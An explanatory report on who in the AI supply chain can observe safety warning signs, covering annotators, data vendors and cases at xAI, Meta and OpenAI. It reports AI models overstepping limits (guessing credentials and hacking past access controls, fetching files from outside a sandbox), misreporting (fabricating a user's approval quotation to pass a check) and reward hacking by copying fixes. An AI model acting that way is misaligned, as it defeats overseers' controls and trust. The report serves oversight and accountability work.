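# Who in the AI supply chain can see warning signs about safety

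## Who helps build an AI system, and what counts as a warning sign?

The AI supply chain is the network of organisations that help build, test and run an AI system. The developer, at the centre of this network, trains a model and decides how to release it. The network also includes chip makers, cloud companies, sellers of training data, outside testers and the businesses that use the finished model. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) searched more than 13,000 public documents for links among such organisations. It started with 36 large model providers and ended with about 9,700 organisations. This count is incomplete because public documents leave out private deals.

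Each organisation sees some part of a model's training, abilities or use, and sometimes that part includes a warning sign. A warning sign is an observation that raises the probability that a model, or the way a company trains or deploys it, will cause serious harm. It need not prove anything, and how useful it is depends on how much it should change someone's estimate of that probability when they hear about it.

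### From chips to customers

A large language model such as Claude Fable 5.1, which the US developer Anthropic released in September 2026, depends on hardware from several companies. NVIDIA and AMD design chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print the circuits. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud install the chips in data centres and rent them out. The engineers who keep those data centres running work for the cloud company, and the developer is its customer. A developer may deal with several cloud companies at once. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes specialist AI firms, including Anthropic, that build on one company's cloud and sell access through another's.

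The rented chips are used for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs score better on some measure. Inference runs the model with its weights fixed to answer a question or carry out a task.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer's own engineers have the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's account of how it trained and tested Fable 5.1, describes a collection of web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training, including methods that let a model use more computing power while it produces an answer. Much of that extra computing goes into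 a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form of post-training, and it involves people from outside the developer. An annotator, a worker who labels data or rates outputs, reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. The main model generates answers, the second model scores them, and training adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Any error in the second model's predictions therefore affects the main model's behaviour. Other post-training takes place in training environments, simulated tasks with an automatic grader, where the model improves by trial and error.

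Annotators usually contract with a data vendor, such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor, rather than with the developer. *Humans in the machine* (2026), from the Turkish news site Bianet, found that they include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs elsewhere. Anthropic hires workers through such vendors to choose between outputs, evaluate safety and attack the model to find its weaknesses.

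Before release, Anthropic ran most of its tests in-house and gave versions of the model to external evaluators, organisations that test for dangerous abilities or behaviour. METR, a non-profit, examined how much the model could speed up AI research. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking models, measured how easily hidden instructions in a web page or file could hijack it. Anthropic then released the same weights in two forms. Fable 5.1 went on general sale with safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, went to vetted organisations.

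The last role is the deployer, an organisation that uses the model in its own work or products. Its staff write the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before anything a user types) and decide which files, tools and accounts the model can access. The industry is less orderly than the word "chain" suggests. As Cen and colleagues note, one firm often fills several roles, and data from users frequently returns to the developer to improve the next model.

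### Objectives, capabilities and deployment practices

An observer might learn about a model's training objectives, capabilities or deployment practices. Fable 5.1 produced a warning sign in each of these areas.

A training objective is whatever earns the model reward during training, which may differ from what the developer meant to reward. Fable 5.1 was trained partly on tasks using a simulated computer screen. A small fraction of these tasks required a login but gave no password. The model could still earn its reward by guessing a common pair such as "admin" and "admin123", or by creating new access keys, so these tasks taught it to bypass access controls to finish a task. Anthropic's staff noticed the pattern while reviewing training records and built a separate test on simulated computers without this flaw. All the company's production models guessed at credentials in every trial, and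 Fable 5.1 tried more serious hacks in about 20% of them. Since the older models also guessed at credentials, the result does not show that this training run created the habit. But an audit found that about half of the computer-use environments either rewarded hacking or made it possible.

A capability is something the model can do, whether or not anyone wants it done. One outside partner placed the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but let it send code to a compiler outside. In one of thousands of trials, the model wrote code that fetched files from outside the sandbox while being compiled. The partner called this a borderline case, and Anthropic rated its severity low, because the model hid nothing and changed nothing outside the test. A single success is enough to show that the model has a capability, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the model would use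 it elsewhere.

Deployment practices cover where a company uses a model, for what, and behind which safeguards. Anthropic's employees use the model for their own work, and in one instance a check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation. The model passed the check by supplying a quotation that the user had never written. Monitoring found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. But the episode is also a warning about the check, because a model needs no technical skill to get past a safeguard that accepts the model's own account of what a person said.

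These examples also show how much the developer's own researchers can see, which is the baseline for comparing everyone else in the chain. They can open the training environments, sample the model's attempts throughout training and read its chain of thought. In long coding tasks, the chain of thought often mentioned a grader that the instructions did not mention. The researchers can also inspect the activity inside the network, test versions without safeguards and monitor use within the company. For this one assessment, experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand and had other models review many more.

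Even so, they missed some problems. Staff had tested the faulty login tasks before training, but with older models that were too weak to find the hacks. Anthropic also acknowledges that external evaluators caught the sandbox incident and a more serious set of incidents in cybersecurity tests, and that its internal evaluations had missed both.

### Judging what an observation is worth

Five questions help to separate a strong warning sign from a weak one.

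1. How direct is it? Anthropic's staff read the records in which a guessed password earned reward. A customer who sees the finished model guess passwords has to infer the objective from the behaviour, and several other causes could produce the same behaviour.
2. How detailed is it? Anthropic asked an earlier model, with access to many of the company's internal messages, to review a draft of its assessment, and the review mentioned two further observations by outside partners. Anthropic replied that it needed a third party's approval to describe them and that neither worried it as much as the sandbox incident. Outsiders know that the two observations exist and can do almost nothing with that.
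3. How early does it come? Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that ongoing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years, and a developer can release and replace several models in that time. Even a prompt discovery may come too late for the model in hand. Anthropic's staff spotted the login problem fairly early in training, yet the company removed the faulty environments only from later runs.
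4. Can the observer interpret it? The same list of scoring rules may look routine to the person who wrote one line of it and alarming to someone who knows what the model is for.
5. Can anyone else check it? After the sandbox incident the partner searched its older records and found that a previous model, Fable 5, had used the same trick. Nobody could say the same of another model, Opus 5, because the partner had tested it only after closing the hole.

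An observation can pass some of these tests and fail others. Annotators work on a model before its release, so their observations come early, but they may lack the context to interpret them. A deployer can describe an incident in full and reproduce it for an investigator, but by then the model is already in use.

### Seeing, understanding and being free to report

An overseer hears of a warning sign only if someone sees it, understands what it means and is free to pass it on. If one of these conditions fails completely, improving the others doesn't help.

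A writer using the pseudonym Katya saw material that would shape a model's objectives but had almost no way to judge whether any of it mattered. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) told her story in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). After losing her marketing work to AI, Katya took a job with Mercor. She joined several hundred people who were inventing questions that users might ask a chatbot, writing ideal answers, and listing in detail what made an answer ideal. Nobody told her whose model it was or what the project was for, and managers spoke only of "the client". The project stopped two days after she started.

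Some of this ignorance is deliberate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check one another's compliance, lists among the difficulties of relying on whistleblowers that they need enough information to report a violation. An organisation can keep each employee from having enough by splitting knowledge among its staff. In at least 90% of the 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied, the whistleblower knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were employees of the organisation responsible, and only two were certainly outsiders. The sample is small and drawn from lists of well-known whistleblowers whose reports got through, so it cannot show how many people stayed silent because they had seen too little. Still, someone who works for a supplier starts without the knowledge of the wrongdoing and the position inside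 the responsible organisation that nearly all of these whistleblowers had.

Even people who understand the warning signs they see may not be free to report them. Some are bound by a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids sharing specified information. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that trade secrecy and copyright can also prevent reporting, and treats this as a reason to pay more attention to whistleblowing. Fear can keep people silent even when no legal barrier exists. Katya and most of the other workers in the article asked for pseudonyms because they expected reprisals, and between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample did suffer retaliation. Whether the law protects people who do not work for the developer depends on the statute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called the coverage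 of contractors and other third parties a central question.

### The accountability horizon

An actor's position in the supply chain also limits what it can see, however alert it is. Cobbe and colleagues called this limit the accountability horizon, the point beyond which an actor cannot see the rest of the chain. A firm generally knows the organisations it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those organisations deal with. Beyond that, it may not know who is involved or what data passes between them.

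Even when those in the chain know who their neighbours are, each holds information that the others lack. A developer may not know what its customers' customers do with the model. A deployer usually cannot inspect the model or learn how the developer trained and tested it. To assess a risk properly, someone has to understand both how the model was made and where people use it, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases no one in the chain understands both. They even doubt that regulation based on risk assessment suits such chains.

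System prompts are one example. Several organisations between the developer and the user may each add instructions, but according to *Position is Power* (2025), each can see only its own. If two harmless sets of instructions combine into a harmful one, nobody who wrote them can see the whole text. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that some risks come from how suppliers' contributions interact, and appear only once the final customer uses the system. That customer may then notice strange behaviour but, as Cobbe and colleagues observe, struggle to work out where in the chain it began.

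An overseer can rarely conclude much from a single report by a supplier or customer. A vendor's worker who reports a strange scoring rule and a deployer who reports strange behaviour may be describing the cause and effect of the same problem, but neither has any way to find the other. Someone has to receive both reports and know enough about the supply chain to connect them, which is hard when nobody has a full map of it.

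Amazon, Microsoft and Google can see further along the supply chain than a firm with one role, because they rent out computing power, sell access to other companies' models and train their own. They also have more reasons to keep quiet, since they may be a developer's supplier, investor and competitor at once. Cobbe and colleagues suggest ways to help companies see further, including tracking data as it moves between firms and making AI providers verify who their customers are, as banks must. They concede that checks on customers and monitoring for misuse reach only one or two steps along the chain.

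## What can data annotators see?

Annotators handle training data one piece at a time, before the developer uses their answers to change the model. They are therefore among the first to notice when a company changes what it rewards, and they sometimes see what customers are doing with a product already on sale. They know much less about the model as a whole.

### What appears on the screen

For each task, an annotator usually sees an item, a question about it and written instructions for answering. The item can be a photograph, a video clip, a recording, a conversation or a set of answers from a model. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google's search results for the data vendor Telus, sees the results of one search from two versions of Google's algorithm and ranks them by how well they meet the user's needs. He took part in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of US data workers by the trade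 union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. At Elon Musk's AI company xAI, annotators on a project to improve the Grok chatbot's visual skills saw eight pictures for each prompt and had to pick at least two of the best matches, according to Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*. Under that rule, an annotator who objects to all eight pictures still has to pick two.

Some annotators are asked to attack the model. A former worker for Outlier, a platform that Scale AI owns, described a task in which they had two hours to break the AI and earned nothing if they failed. Workers on such tasks learn how safeguards fail, which few other annotators do.

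Real customers' data can appear on the screen too. In *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, Smith (2025) described four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot through Outlier and another platform, Alignerr. They saw names, phone numbers, email addresses and sometimes explicit photos. They found unredacted personal details more often in Meta's projects than in similar work for other clients. Meta replied that it deliberately limits what contractors see, but that it lets them view certain personal information on projects about personalisation. Smith also notes that Apple's contractors were already hearing sensitive recordings from its Siri assistant in 2019.

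Annotators often can't tell from their screens who wants the work or why. Katya, the former marketer who took a job with Mercor, never learned whose model she was helping to train. Plenty of annotators know the client, and many of the workers in the US study named Google. Even then, they may not know the work's purpose. One worker who had labelled satellite images wondered what they were used for. Another was certain that the work would be used in warfare and policing, but nothing in the study confirms this.

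Annotators can occasionally tell from a task what the model is meant to do. An annotator at Mercor was training a model to make hiring decisions in place of a recruiter. A worker on Google projects rated AI tasks that were themselves about rating AI tasks, which suggests that someone wanted a model to do the rating.

### Employees and contractors

How much annotators can work out depends heavily on who employs them. In 2025 xAI directly employed hundreds of annotators, whom it called AI tutors. Meta bought much of this work from vendors. Some of Google's raters are a further step removed from the company, because its vendor GlobalLogic employs some raters directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms.

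Annotators employed by the developer can learn a lot outside the task itself. They receive notes from human resources, hear what managers want and talk to people on neighbouring teams. They also know which product their work is for, so they can try it after its release and see whether it behaves as the instructions suggested. Contractors mostly see a queue of tasks and the vendor's managers. If they ask what a task is for, the question has to go back through one or two other companies, and the people who receive it may not know either.

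The two groups also differ in what they risk by asking questions. An annotator at Sama, a vendor with a large office in Nairobi, told Swedish reporters, "If you start asking questions, you are gone." Sama's staff had also signed confidentiality agreements. People employed directly by the developer can also be at risk. Several of the former xAI and X staff who spoke to journalists asked for anonymity because they feared for their careers.

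### Grok, from the waiver to the scandal

Annotators at xAI saw signs of trouble months before it became an international scandal. In the *Washington Post* article *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reconstructed the events from documents and from interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, Musk's social network.

In spring 2025 xAI asked its human data team, which shapes how Grok responds to users, to sign a waiver accepting exposure to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". Some of the team suspected that the company was now willing to produce whatever would keep people using the chatbot. They had reason to worry, but the waiver alone was weak evidence of this. In the US study, 70% of respondents said their employers had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. A developer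 also needs people to look at such material to teach a model to refuse requests for it.

The data team saw more warning signs after Musk left his government post in May and became a constant presence at xAI. Soon afterwards, human resources told the team to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable working with explicit material. xAI had originally advised people on several teams to skip sexual content so that Grok would not learn to make it, but two people said this was no longer the rule by summer. Someone working on the image generator heard that it was fine to label AI-generated nudes.

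The new rule was much stronger evidence than the waiver. A rule about what to skip determines what goes into the training data, so the people who apply it see a change of objective almost as soon as the company makes it. The audio work is harder to explain innocently than the labelling of nudes, which could also help to train a filter that blocks them. Annotators heard users' sexual conversations with Grok, including some that Tesla customers had in their cars, while the team was training Grok to take part in such conversations. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI faced internal controversy over ‘Project Rabbit’* describes workers reading semi-pornographic scripts and transcribing explicit exchanges, which one former employee called "basically audio porn".

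The person on the image generator also reported seeing frequent requests for Grok to "undress" someone, starting that spring, and estimated that it complied about 90% of the time. This one worker's estimate depends on how xAI chose what to send for labelling. If Grok's refusals produced no picture and so rarely reached the image team, the true rate was lower. Even a far lower rate would have been alarming in a tool that xAI was about to offer to everyone on a social network. The behaviour was also public by June, when a post on X about Grok undressing or editing photos of real women drew more than 27 million views. The annotators also reported that people inside the company were looking at such images and had permission to label them.

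On 21 September 2025, Business Insider (2025) reported that some xAI workers had encountered AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Its reporters interviewed more than 30 current and former workers, 12 of whom said they had encountered sexually explicit material, according to Republic World's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Faces New Controversy*. Some of what they saw was users' requests for abuse images. The interviewees were not a random sample and different teams saw different material, so the figures can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole workforce. But 12 accounts suggest that the problem was not limited to one worker's experience.

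Public statistics offered a partial check on the workers' accounts. US technology companies send reports of child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Tangermann's *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* noted that xAI filed no reports with the centre for 2024, while its competitors OpenAI and Anthropic had reported cases. Across all companies, the centre received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024. It received more than 440,000 in the first half of 2025, up from fewer than 6,000 in the first half of 2024. These totals don't show xAI's share, and the lack of xAI reports for 2024 does not prove that the company hid what its annotators were seeing in 2025. A regulator with both the workers' accounts and xAI's filings for the same year could have made a much better comparison.

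In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, which let anyone with an account alter a picture of a real person. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, according to Common Sense Media (2026). Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission also opened investigations.

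Musk said that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He also said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that when "adversarial hacking" of its prompts causes something unexpected, the company fixes the bug immediately. The first statement doesn't contradict the estimate of 23,000, because an image can sexualise a child without showing nudity. The second is harder to reconcile with the image worker's account. If Grok met most requests to undress people, users didn't need to hack it, although whether each picture was illegal depended on whom it showed and where. X later announced that it would block such pictures of real people in places where they are illegal. The *Post* found that users in the United States could still make them in the Grok app.

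The annotators' accounts had been public for more than three months when the scandal broke, and the rule had changed about six months before it. Safety teams at X had also repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities, according to Siddiqui and colleagues, and had struggled to find out which xAI team to contact. For most of 2025, xAI's own AI safety team had two or three members. More observant annotators would probably have made little difference, because several people had already seen and understood the problem.

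### Meta's smart glasses

Sama's annotators in Nairobi saw as much of other people's private lives, but far less of the company that wanted the data. They worked on Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, which record what the wearer sees and can answer questions about it. Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments* describes the job as labelling images, video and speech, for example by drawing boxes around objects so Meta's AI could learn to recognise them.

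On 27 February 2026 the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* published accounts from several of these workers, which TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses* summarises. The workers had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, and had also seen bank cards. In one clip a man put his glasses down on a bedside table, and his wife then came in and undressed. One worker doubted that the wearers knew what they were recording, "because if they knew, they wouldn't be recording".

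According to *Meta promised it wouldn't spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026), Meta said that it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with its AI, as its privacy policy states, and that it first filters the data to protect privacy. Annotators are unusually well placed to test this claim because they see what gets through the filter. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reports that they could see faces, bodies and personal documents. A few such clips are enough to show that the filter misses things. Annotators can't tell how often this happens, because they never see what the filter removed, and only Meta could compare that with what got through.

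This was a warning sign about how Meta collected and handled training data, and it revealed little about what the finished model could do. Regulators may have taken it up so quickly because it was easy to understand and fell under laws they already enforced. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office wrote to Meta in early March to ask how it processes and reviews the footage. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan group, petitioned Kenya's data protection commissioner on 6 March. By 31 March the commissioner had confirmed an investigation and promised to publish the findings, according to The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper. In the United States, two people filed a class action on 4 March accusing Meta of not disclosing that workers in Kenya reviewed the footage. An amended version of 31 August also covers bystanders whom the glasses recorded, according to The News International's *Meta glasses lawsuit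 now covers people who never wore them* (2026).

The workers lost their jobs well before any regulator had published a finding. Meta ended the contract, and on 16 April, less than seven weeks after the Swedish report, Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice of redundancy. Most of them had worked on the Meta contract, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*, and Sama had tried unsuccessfully to persuade Meta to reconsider.

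Meta and Sama disagree about why their contract ended. Meta said that it dropped Sama "because they don't meet our standards", but did not say which standards. Sama answered that it had consistently met Meta's requirements for security and quality and had never heard of any failure. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement believes that the contract ended because workers had talked. He suggests in Landymore's *Meta Had the Worst Possible Response* that the standards were "standards of secrecy". Meta did not respond to that allegation.

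The timing fits Wambalo's explanation. It would also fit if Meta wanted distance from an embarrassing supplier, or objected to a breach of confidentiality, which would have much the same effect as retaliation. Meta's exact motive may hardly matter to an annotator at another vendor who is deciding whether to speak. A few people talked to reporters and more than a thousand lost their jobs, so anyone in a similar position now has to think about their colleagues' income as well as their own.

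### How common these conditions are

Both cases became known because journalists pursued them, so they can't show what annotation is usually like. The US study gives a broader view. TechEquity ran it with AWU-CWA, the Communications Workers of America union for workers at Google's parent company, Alphabet. They surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Respondents named 28 vendors as their employers.

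The organisers tested the questionnaire on union members, posted it on social media and passed it around networks of workers. Participation was voluntary, and the form, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, stated that the results would inform policy ideas and support workers' organisations. People with grievances were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages may be quite different for US annotators in general. The interviews are more useful as accounts of how particular jobs work.

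Annotators' accounts suggest that most changes to instructions mean very little. A fact checker in Florida described three or four revisions "back to back to back" and blamed poor instructions for most of the unusable work. A GlobalLogic rater had become skilled at checking a model's answers when her tasks changed without warning, and she now does something different every day. Only 14% of respondents found the measures of their performance completely clear. Respondents had been with their current employer for a median of one year. Annotators could easily mistake a change like xAI's for a routine revision, and many would be too new to know the old rule.

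Annotators can learn from some revisions to their instructions. Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge. In late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Anyone who had read both versions could tell that less qualified people would now be judging technical material.

Annotators may also know more than the developer's researchers about how unreliable the labels are. More than half of the respondents with a target time for each task said it was often too short for accurate work. A Telus worker had five paid minutes to check a video for rule violations, even when the video lasted three hours. Andrew Lauzon, who rates answers through GlobalLogic, said managers told raters to ask Gemini, Google's own model, when they didn't know something, because independent research took too long. The developer's researchers can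 measure how often two annotators disagree, but they can't tell from a label whether someone guessed or copied the answer from another model. In RLHF, such mistakes can carry over into the model's behaviour, though the study has no evidence on whether that happened in any particular model.

Survey respondents also answered questions about AI's effects on society, and 74% were concerned about disinformation and 54% about surveillance. An overseer should give these figures little weight as warning signs, because people's fears about AI may have nothing to do with anything they saw at work.

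### What an overseer could make of an annotator's report

The observations from xAI, Sama and Google's raters do very differently on the five tests of a warning sign.

| Observation | Direct? | Detailed? | Early? | Could the annotator interpret it? | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI starts labelling sexual content | Yes, about the training data | Fairly: staff described the old and new rules | About half a year before the scandal | Mostly, because they knew the product | Yes, if xAI hands over its instructions |
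| Grok meets 90% of "undress" requests | Partly: the worker saw only a selection | No: one estimate, with no published count | Before the wider release, but after users could make such requests | Only with knowledge of how xAI chose the images | Yes, from xAI's logs |
| Private footage reaches Sama | Yes | Yes: several workers described particular clips | No: the glasses were already on sale | Yes | Yes, from Meta's records |
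| Raters copy answers from Gemini | Yes, about how people made the labels | Partly: one rater described the practice | Probably before the labels were used in training | Partly: the effect on the model is unknown | With difficulty, because labels may leave no trace of it |

When annotators review real use, harm may already be under way, because developers collect the conversations and footage from a product that people already have. An annotator's report can still come in time to affect the next model or a wider release of the same one, as it could have at xAI.

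Annotators are in a poor position to judge a model's overall abilities. They see a few outputs at a time, in response to prompts that someone else usually chose. Comparing two answers shows them which is better, but not what the model could do with more time, with tools or without its safeguards. Bad outputs are also a normal part of the job. One rater caught a model recommending ginkgo, a herbal supplement, for a serious movement disorder, and called the advice "completely false". This is worrying if the model was already giving medical advice to the public, but if it was an early version, the rater was doing what the developer needed and the low mark may have helped to correct the error. The rater may not be able to tell from the screen which was the case.

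Annotators also don't usually find out what happened to their labels. A developer can train on them, keep them for testing, use them to build a filter or throw them away. Some workers in the US study couldn't learn why a client had rejected a task. If a model later behaves the way the instructions seemed designed to make it behave, that is some evidence that the labels had an effect, but not proof. The developer's researchers can settle this by training the model with and without the batch and comparing the results. An annotator can at best tell an overseer which instructions and batch to ask the developer about.

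## What can suppliers of expert feedback and training tasks see?

A data vendor that runs an annotation project handles both the instructions and the labels, and may do similar work for rival developers. Specialist firms build training environments, which the larger data vendors now sell too. All these companies handle the rules that turn a model's answer into a score, so they work closer to the training objective than a person who rates one answer at a time.

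### How a judgement becomes an objective

Developers buy expert feedback because computers can't check most kinds of work. A computer can test whether a program runs, so a model can learn to code by trial and error without anyone reading the result. Nobody has an equivalent test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. Phoenix (凤凰网) reports that developers have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write down what good work in their field looks like.

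In RLHF, the model that learns to predict people's choices between answers is the reward model. It gives every answer a number, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links those numbers to the choices:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being the expert's choice. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A's chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the experts' choices as well as possible. The experts take no part in the next stage, in which the main model is trained to get higher scores from the reward model, which stand in for the experts' judgment.

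A rubric, a set of written scoring rules, makes the score easier to inspect. Experts list the criteria that should earn or lose credit and decide how much each one counts. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares this job to designing the bar exam for lawyers. A person or another model then marks each answer on every criterion, multiplies each mark by its weight and adds up the results. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor's contractors also apply rubrics themselves, for example to financial memos and legal briefs.

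To use the scores, the developer has the model answer the same question several times. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Barber and Denain explain in an industry survey for the research group Epoch AI that the model learns nothing if every attempt gets the same score.

### What one weight can do

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a plan for a café that will cost $60,000 to open. The owner expects to make a profit of $5,000 a month and earn back the cost in six months. In one answer, the chatbot drily points out that this will take twelve months. In the other, it calls the plan inspiring, gives sound advice about hiring, and repeats the six-month figure. A rater scores both answers out of ten on three criteria.

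| | Accurate answer | Pleasing answer | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Clarity | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Warmth | 4 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total, old weights** | **38** | **31** | | |
| **Total, new weights** | **46** | **49** | | |

The accurate answer scores four marks higher on accuracy and five lower on warmth. If accuracy has a weight of 3 and warmth a weight of w, its lead is 12 − 5w, so it loses when w is above 2.4.

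Suppose the model gives the accurate answer 80% of the time. Under the old weights, its average score is 36.6. The accurate answer scores 1.4 above that average and the pleasing answer 5.6 below, so training makes the accurate answer even more common. Under the new weights, the average is 46.6. The accurate answer scores 0.6 below it and the pleasing answer 2.4 above, so training pushes the model towards repeating the owner's mistake.

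The rater gives the same marks under both sets of weights, so they cannot notice the change. Someone with the rubric can work out the effect of the change before the model writes anything. One extra mark for warmth now makes up for one lost mark for accuracy, whereas the old weights required three. Anyone with both versions also knows that the developer is giving warmth more weight relative to accuracy.

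One rubric is still weak evidence. More warmth may suit a product for people in distress, and the developer may use the rubric for only a few questions or train for accuracy separately. A contractor who wrote a single rubric can't rule out these possibilities. A vendor's project manager who sees the weight on warmth rise across hundreds of rubrics for the same client has a much better reason to worry.

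### Training environments and their graders

In a training environment, the score depends on what the model does as well as what it writes. A task gives the model an instruction and a set of permitted actions, such as running code or clicking buttons. An automatic grader then produces a score, which is used in training like a rubric score. Barber and Denain describe environments that imitate Excel, Airbnb and a Bloomberg terminal. In the Airbnb copy, the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and the grader checks its final answer.

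Some graders apply a rubric. Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* describes a builder that fills a simulated office with documents and asks the model to compare two companies' maximum total liabilities. The builder writes the rubric's criteria for an accurate response and tries to word them so that the model can't earn credit by a trick.

Tricks of this kind are called reward hacking. In a common coding task, the model receives a program with a bug and a set of tests that the program fails. If the task's builder carelessly leaves later versions in the project's history, the model can copy the finished repair from there. Suppose two of 64 attempts pass the tests, one by repairing the bug and one by copying. The grader gives both full marks, so training encourages copying as much as repairing, even though a person who read the two attempts could immediately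 tell them apart.

Vendors see models exploiting graders, and it worries them. Barber and Denain collected views from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers, who consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. One founder said checking for it takes "many many iterations". Reward hacking remained a top concern even though models had become better at avoiding it over the previous year. The interviewees have a commercial interest in making quality sound difficult, but buyers and sellers agreed on this point.

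A vendor mostly sees reward hacking before delivery, when it tests its tasks on whatever models it can use. Anthropic's staff missed the flaw in their login tasks because the older models they tested with were too weak to find it. A vendor without access to the developer's newest model is likely to have the same problem. Once training starts, the model attempts the tasks on the developer's machines, and the vendor may never learn that a task it sold taught the model to cheat.

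A vendor also learns how difficult developers want tasks to be. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A developer may drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. An order for harder tasks of the same type is therefore a hint that the developer's model has learned to do the old ones, although the vendor can't see the results.

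### Which abilities developers order

Mathematics and coding tasks came first because their answers are easy to check. Barber and Denain found that demand for coding tasks was still strong, though one interviewee thought demand for mathematics might be shrinking. Demand for office tasks, such as filing expense reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records, was growing fast. Developers also wanted longer tasks with many steps across several programs. An overseer who saw these orders would learn which jobs developers hope to automate next, but most of the orders would look harmless to anyone searching for signs of serious danger.

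Vendors may never see the more worrying training tasks, because developers build some environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential and partly because they know certain subjects better than any supplier. Barber and Denain give AI research as an example of such a subject. This matters because a model that can improve other models could speed up every other risk. Outsiders do build some AI research tasks. For example, Prime Intellect, which pays people to create environments, has offered bounties for them, including a race to train a small language model quickly. But an overseer who relied on vendors alone would probably underestimate how much developers train models to do AI research.

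Software companies that work with AI developers may also see some warning signs. Anthropic has worked with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI with Shopify and Stripe. The terms are private, but Barber and Denain think it likely that the software companies often help create the training environments or tasks. A biology software firm in that position might recognise a dangerous request that a general data vendor would miss.

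### OpenAI's contractors

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media published leaked documents and interviews that show how vendors and contractors handle expert feedback on a large scale. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) described hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rated and criticised the chatbot's replies. The contractors didn't see usernames. OpenAI said it tries to remove personal details first but admitted that some get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

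The documents showed contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, or less quick to flatter and agree, and to stop presenting itself as human. This reverses the café example, because the developer is reducing the reward for pleasing the user. Several lawsuits allege that excessive flattery by an earlier OpenAI model, 4o, contributed to users' suicides. A contractor who read these instructions would learn that OpenAI was still working on the problem, but couldn't tell from them alone whether the newer model was dangerous or whether the correction was succeeding.

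A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that a single OpenAI project can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document. Mercor alone hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, about 80% of them in the United States, a company spokesperson told Fortune. With this many people involved, some instructions will probably leak, but most contractors see such a small part of the work that a leak from any one of them may reveal little.

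Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom worked for Mercor. One said that people used AI to do their rating "all the time" and that managers frequently dismissed them for it. Another admitted doing this and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor said its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

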